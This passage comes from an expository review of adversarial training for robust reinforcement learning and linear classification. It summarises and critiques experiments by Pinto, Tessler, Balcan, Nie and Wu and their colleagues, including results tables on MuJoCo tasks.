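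For example, suppose a cart on a frictionless track has a motor that can push with any force between −1 and 1. An adversary that shifts every action with strength α = 0.1 can turn a full push of 1 into anything from 0.8 to 1. A heavier cart accelerates as the original would with a weaker push, so these shifts can imitate a cart up to 25% heavier. They can't imitate a lighter cart, because a lighter cart at full push accelerates faster than the original can. An exact solution would therefore have a guarantee for the heavier cart but not for the lighter one.

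### Early experiments with simulated robots

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots while an adversary pushed them. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act much like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force against the direction of motion. The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the feet of a two-legged walker, but it could apply forces there that the robot's own motors could not.

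The robot and the adversary take turns learning, and each stays fixed while the other trains. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. It has to keep learning because the robot could otherwise adapt to one particular pattern of pushes. The maximum force it can apply sets the perturbation strength. Pinto and colleagues warn that a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can prevent the robot from ever succeeding.

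Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, and moving four simple robots called HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d. For comparison, they trained policies with the same learning algorithm, TRPO, but no adversary. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. In tests without any disturbance, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average reward on the four robot tasks. Both methods did about equally well at balancing the pole, which was an easy task. Pinto and colleagues also report that the adversarially trained policies performed better under changes in mass and friction.

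Tessler and colleagues tested both of their models, in which an adversary either replaces or shifts the agent's actions. They added a network for the adversary to DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another, called the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow. On the Hopper task, they tried perturbation strengths from 0.01 to 0.2 and updated the agent between 2 and 20 times for each update of the adversary. They trained each version five times and tested it on body masses not used in training.

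Tessler and colleagues found that strengths of 0.1 to 0.15 worked best with replacement. They found no clear pattern with shifting, where slight changes in the settings could radically change the results. They chose 0.1 for both models and kept it for the other tasks.

To imitate sudden forces, Tessler and colleagues replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed probability. This test is milder than the training, because a random action usually does less harm than the worst one. On most tasks, both adversarial methods beat plain DDPG, with and without disturbances, though neither consistently beat the other. On the pole-balancing task, the policy trained with replacement did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper may not have suited this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to prevent the agent from learning to balance the pole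 at all.

One result conflicts with the theory of the replacement game. In an exact solution, it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary moves first. In training, however, performance fell when the adversary received more updates than the agent. This may be because the agent had fewer updates, or because a fast-learning adversary drove the agent towards a poor solution.

### Why would an adversary help when nothing disturbs the agent?

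No policy can score higher on the original problem than the optimal policy. If adversarial training produces a higher score without disturbances than ordinary training does, ordinary training must have fallen short of the optimum, and the adversary must have made learning easier in some way.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser, but the agent may instead improve because the interference makes it explore more. To separate these explanations, they let the agent collect experience without interference and kept the adversary only in the learning updates. The improvement remained when the adversary was one that shifts the agent's actions, which supports regularisation. An adversary that replaces actions helped only if it also interfered during data collection, so exploration mattered in that case. Agents trained with replacement beat plain DDPG even without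 the usual random exploration noise.

Testing random noise in the actions helps show whether an adversary's benefit could come from extra randomness alone. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) added such noise to TD3, a successor to DDPG. The noise raised the undisturbed score on HalfCheetah from 9,745 to 11,167 but lowered it on three other tasks. This is evidence against a general benefit from noise, though an adversary may lead the agent to more informative states than random noise does.

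Tuning could also explain some of the improvement. The adversarial methods have two more settings than plain DDPG, the perturbation strength and the ratio of updates, and Tessler and colleagues chose both on Hopper. That tuning could have inflated the Hopper results, but it is less likely to explain the gains on tasks where they kept the same settings.

Nie and colleagues reran both methods and did not find the improvement. Without disturbances, the adversarial policies did worse than plain TD3 on all four tasks, even using the better of the two scores on each task. On HalfCheetah they scored 1,461, compared with 9,745 for TD3. If the rerun kept the older DDPG algorithm, part of this gap comes from the algorithm rather than the adversary. But the results give little reason to expect adversarial training to improve undisturbed performance in general.

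### How taking turns can miss a robust equilibrium

Training can also fail when both sides respond perfectly to each other. Exact alternating updates converge in the replacement game, but convergence isn't guaranteed in other games. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such training can fail on a simple classification problem.

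A classifier assigns each object to class 1 or class −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum of the object's features. Feature i averages μ_i in class 1 and −μ_i in class −1, and the features are independent within each class. The adversary can shift every feature of every object by up to ε. Feature i is non-robust if |μ_i| ≤ ε, because the adversary can then erase the average difference between the classes, or reverse it if |μ_i| < ε.

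Suppose μ_i is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The adversary does the most harm by shifting the feature by 0.02 towards the other class, so its average in class 1 becomes −0.01. A classifier trained on the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then shifts the feature the other way, which raises its average in class 1 to 0.03, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

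In equilibrium, the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that it averages zero in both classes. The classifier then gains nothing from the feature and gives it zero weight, which leaves the adversary no reason to change the shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features. Alternating play does not reach this equilibrium because the adversary always responds to a non-zero weight with the full shift. The weights provably never settle if the penalty on large weights is strong enough and there are enough non-robust features, each with an average less than half of ε.

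Balcan and colleagues' remedy is to make the classifier anticipate the adversary's response. If y is the correct class, x the list of features and w the list of weights, the classifier's loss on an object is the larger of 0 and 1 − y(w·x). The worst shift adds ε times the sum of the weights' sizes to the second expression. The classifier can therefore minimise the average of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε Σ|w_i|),

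plus the usual quadratic penalty on the weights. The adversary has again become a penalty term. If every object has a positive loss, a weight of w_i on a non-robust feature lowers the average loss by at most |μ_i w_i| but adds ε|w_i|, so it never pays. Balcan and colleagues extend this to the general case.

In their simulation, 2,000 non-robust features had the same averages and shifts as in the example above, and one robust feature matched the correct class 70% of the time. The classifier trained by alternation classified every undisturbed object correctly, but the adversary could make it misclassify any of them. The classifier that accounted for the shift relied mainly on the robust feature and was correct 70% of the time, with or without the adversary.

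Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an adversary that could change each pixel by about a quarter of the brightness range. After ten rounds, the classifier trained in anticipation of the changes was right about 80% of the time under attack, while the one from alternating training was right about 20% of the time. When the adversary could change pixels by half the range, both methods failed completely.

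With a single small update per round, the two methods did about equally well under attack. Compared with one update, two lowered the alternating method's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and three lowered it by almost 20. The theorem assumes complete best responses, so it doesn't prove that training with small updates must fail.

### Anticipating the worst action

The remedy for linear classifiers requires a formula for the worst shift, which neural networks generally lack. Nie and colleagues estimate the worst perturbation instead. In their model, the adversary can add any δ of limited size to the agent's action. They don't train a separate adversary, because it would need experience of its own. They train a second critic, which values an action x in state s on the assumption that the worst perturbation will follow at every later step:

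Q_adv(s, x) = r(s, x) + γ E[min over δ of Q_adv(s′, μ(s′) + δ)].

Here μ is the agent's policy, and the average is over the next state s′. At every update, the imaginary adversary takes a few gradient steps to find an approximately worst δ for the current policy.

To preserve performance when there are no disturbances, the agent maximises a weighted average of the ordinary value and the worst-case value, with 40% to 60% of the weight on the ordinary value. When an update that improves one value would lower the other, the method removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other gradient before combining them.

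The table gives average scores from the TD3 experiments. Each cell shows the undisturbed score, then the score under the strongest attack.

| Task | Plain TD3 | TD3 with random noise | Tessler and colleagues (better of two) | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | **6,228 / 2,853** |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | **4,725 / 1,172** |
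| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | **3,618 / 914** |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | **12,088 / 3,228** |

Nie and colleagues' method has the highest average score in every cell, but under the strongest attack its lead over the next best method is smaller than the reported margin of error on every task except Ant. Its policies lose 54% to 75% of their score under this attack. They gain more against a weaker attack that uses an ordinary critic to choose the perturbation. On Walker2d, the new policy scores 4,006 under that attack, compared with 1,938 for plain TD3.

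Combining the gradients carefully accounted for much of the undisturbed gain. Without that step, the method's undisturbed scores were 5,587 on Ant and 3,073 on Hopper, almost the same as plain TD3's. The approach also worked with PPO, an algorithm that uses stochastic policies. On Hopper, it raised PPO's undisturbed score from 3,180 to 3,413 and its score under the strongest attack from 1,473 to 2,575.

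### Restraining the adversary

A separately trained adversary can also become so harmful that the agent learns little. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an unrestrained adversary kept driving a simulated walker into low, slow and tilted positions, where it got little practice at running. They also cite a finding by Zhang, Hu and Başar that Pinto and colleagues' method can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

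Wu and colleagues give the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the robot's reward and R(s) measures how close the robot is to failing. The R(s) term discourages the adversary from pushing the robot towards failure. For example, if torso height has a threshold of 1 and a weight of 1 in R(s), a height of 0.6 lowers the adversary's reward by 0.4 per step. In a test on the walker, weakening attacks in risky states led to higher and steadier scores, while strengthening them there destabilised training.

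However, the robot neither gains nor loses R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum and its equilibrium may not have a worst-case guarantee. The robot may also get less practice recovering from pushes that nearly knock it over.

The other problem arises when an algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Many algorithms do this because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. If the critics estimate 100 and 80, the algorithm uses 80, which is 10 below their average. Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary makes the critics disagree more, so the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. They add a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the estimates, divided by their average size.

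They introduced the division to make the penalty insensitive to the scale of the rewards, but it does the opposite. If all rewards are 10 times as large, the critics' main squared error becomes 100 times as large, but the penalty becomes only 10 times as large. Without the division, both would become 100 times as large.

The penalty's measured effect also varies erratically with its weight. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.01 raised the average score on all four tasks compared with no penalty, but a weight of 0.001 lowered it on all four. Each setting had only five training runs, so random variation may account for much of this pattern.

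For a harder test, Wu and colleagues held each trained policy fixed and trained a new adversary against it. The table compares their method with the best of the four earlier adversarial methods on each task and shows standard deviations across the five runs.

| Task | Wu and colleagues | Best earlier adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | **300 ± 47** | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper-Stand | **190 ± 191** | 153 ± 112 |
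| Cheetah-Run | **310 ± 27** | 293 ± 42 |
| Cartpole-Balance | **498.5 ± 0.3** | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

All four differences are smaller than either method's standard deviation, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. On Walker-Run and Hopper-Stand, the best earlier method is the one Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. The comparison also doesn't test how a policy trained without an adversary performs under attack. Wu and colleagues give only undisturbed scores for plain SAC, the algorithm their method builds on, so we can't tell from this test how much adversarial training itself helped.

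### Perturbations that training did and did not include

Nie and colleagues attack their policies with the same kind of action perturbations they used in training. Matching the strength also helps. Policies trained at 0.2 to 0.25 did best when tested with perturbations of up to 0.2. A learned attack can show that a policy is vulnerable but can't guarantee that it is robust, because a better attacker might do more harm. This also applies to the newly trained adversaries of Wu and colleagues.

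The random replacements that Tessler and colleagues tested also fall partly within the set of perturbations allowed in training. An adversary that may take over with probability 0.1 could choose random actions, so an exact solution's guarantee would cover random replacement at any probability up to 0.1. The only evidence for higher probabilities comes from the experiments.

Training against an adversary can make a policy more robust to one kind of perturbation but lower its performance under another. In the Walker2d experiments of Nie and colleagues, the adversarially trained policies of Tessler and colleagues lost only 9% of their undisturbed score under the weaker critic-based attack, while plain TD3 lost 51%. But under small random perturbations, plain TD3 scored 3,925 and the adversarially trained policies scored 2,571.

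The adversaries in these experiments altered actions or applied forces, so changing mass or friction tests whether robustness extends beyond the training perturbations. Pinto et al. and Tessler et al. both report better results under such changes. Wu et al. tested their policies across a range of physical parameters with no adversary present. On Walker-Run, the average score was 264 with their best penalty weight and 214 with QARL, an earlier method that controls how rationally the adversary acts during training. On Cheetah-Run, the scores were 241 and 233. These tests ran in a simulator with parameters the experimenters chose, so they are weaker evidence about a physical robot, where several unknown errors may occur together.
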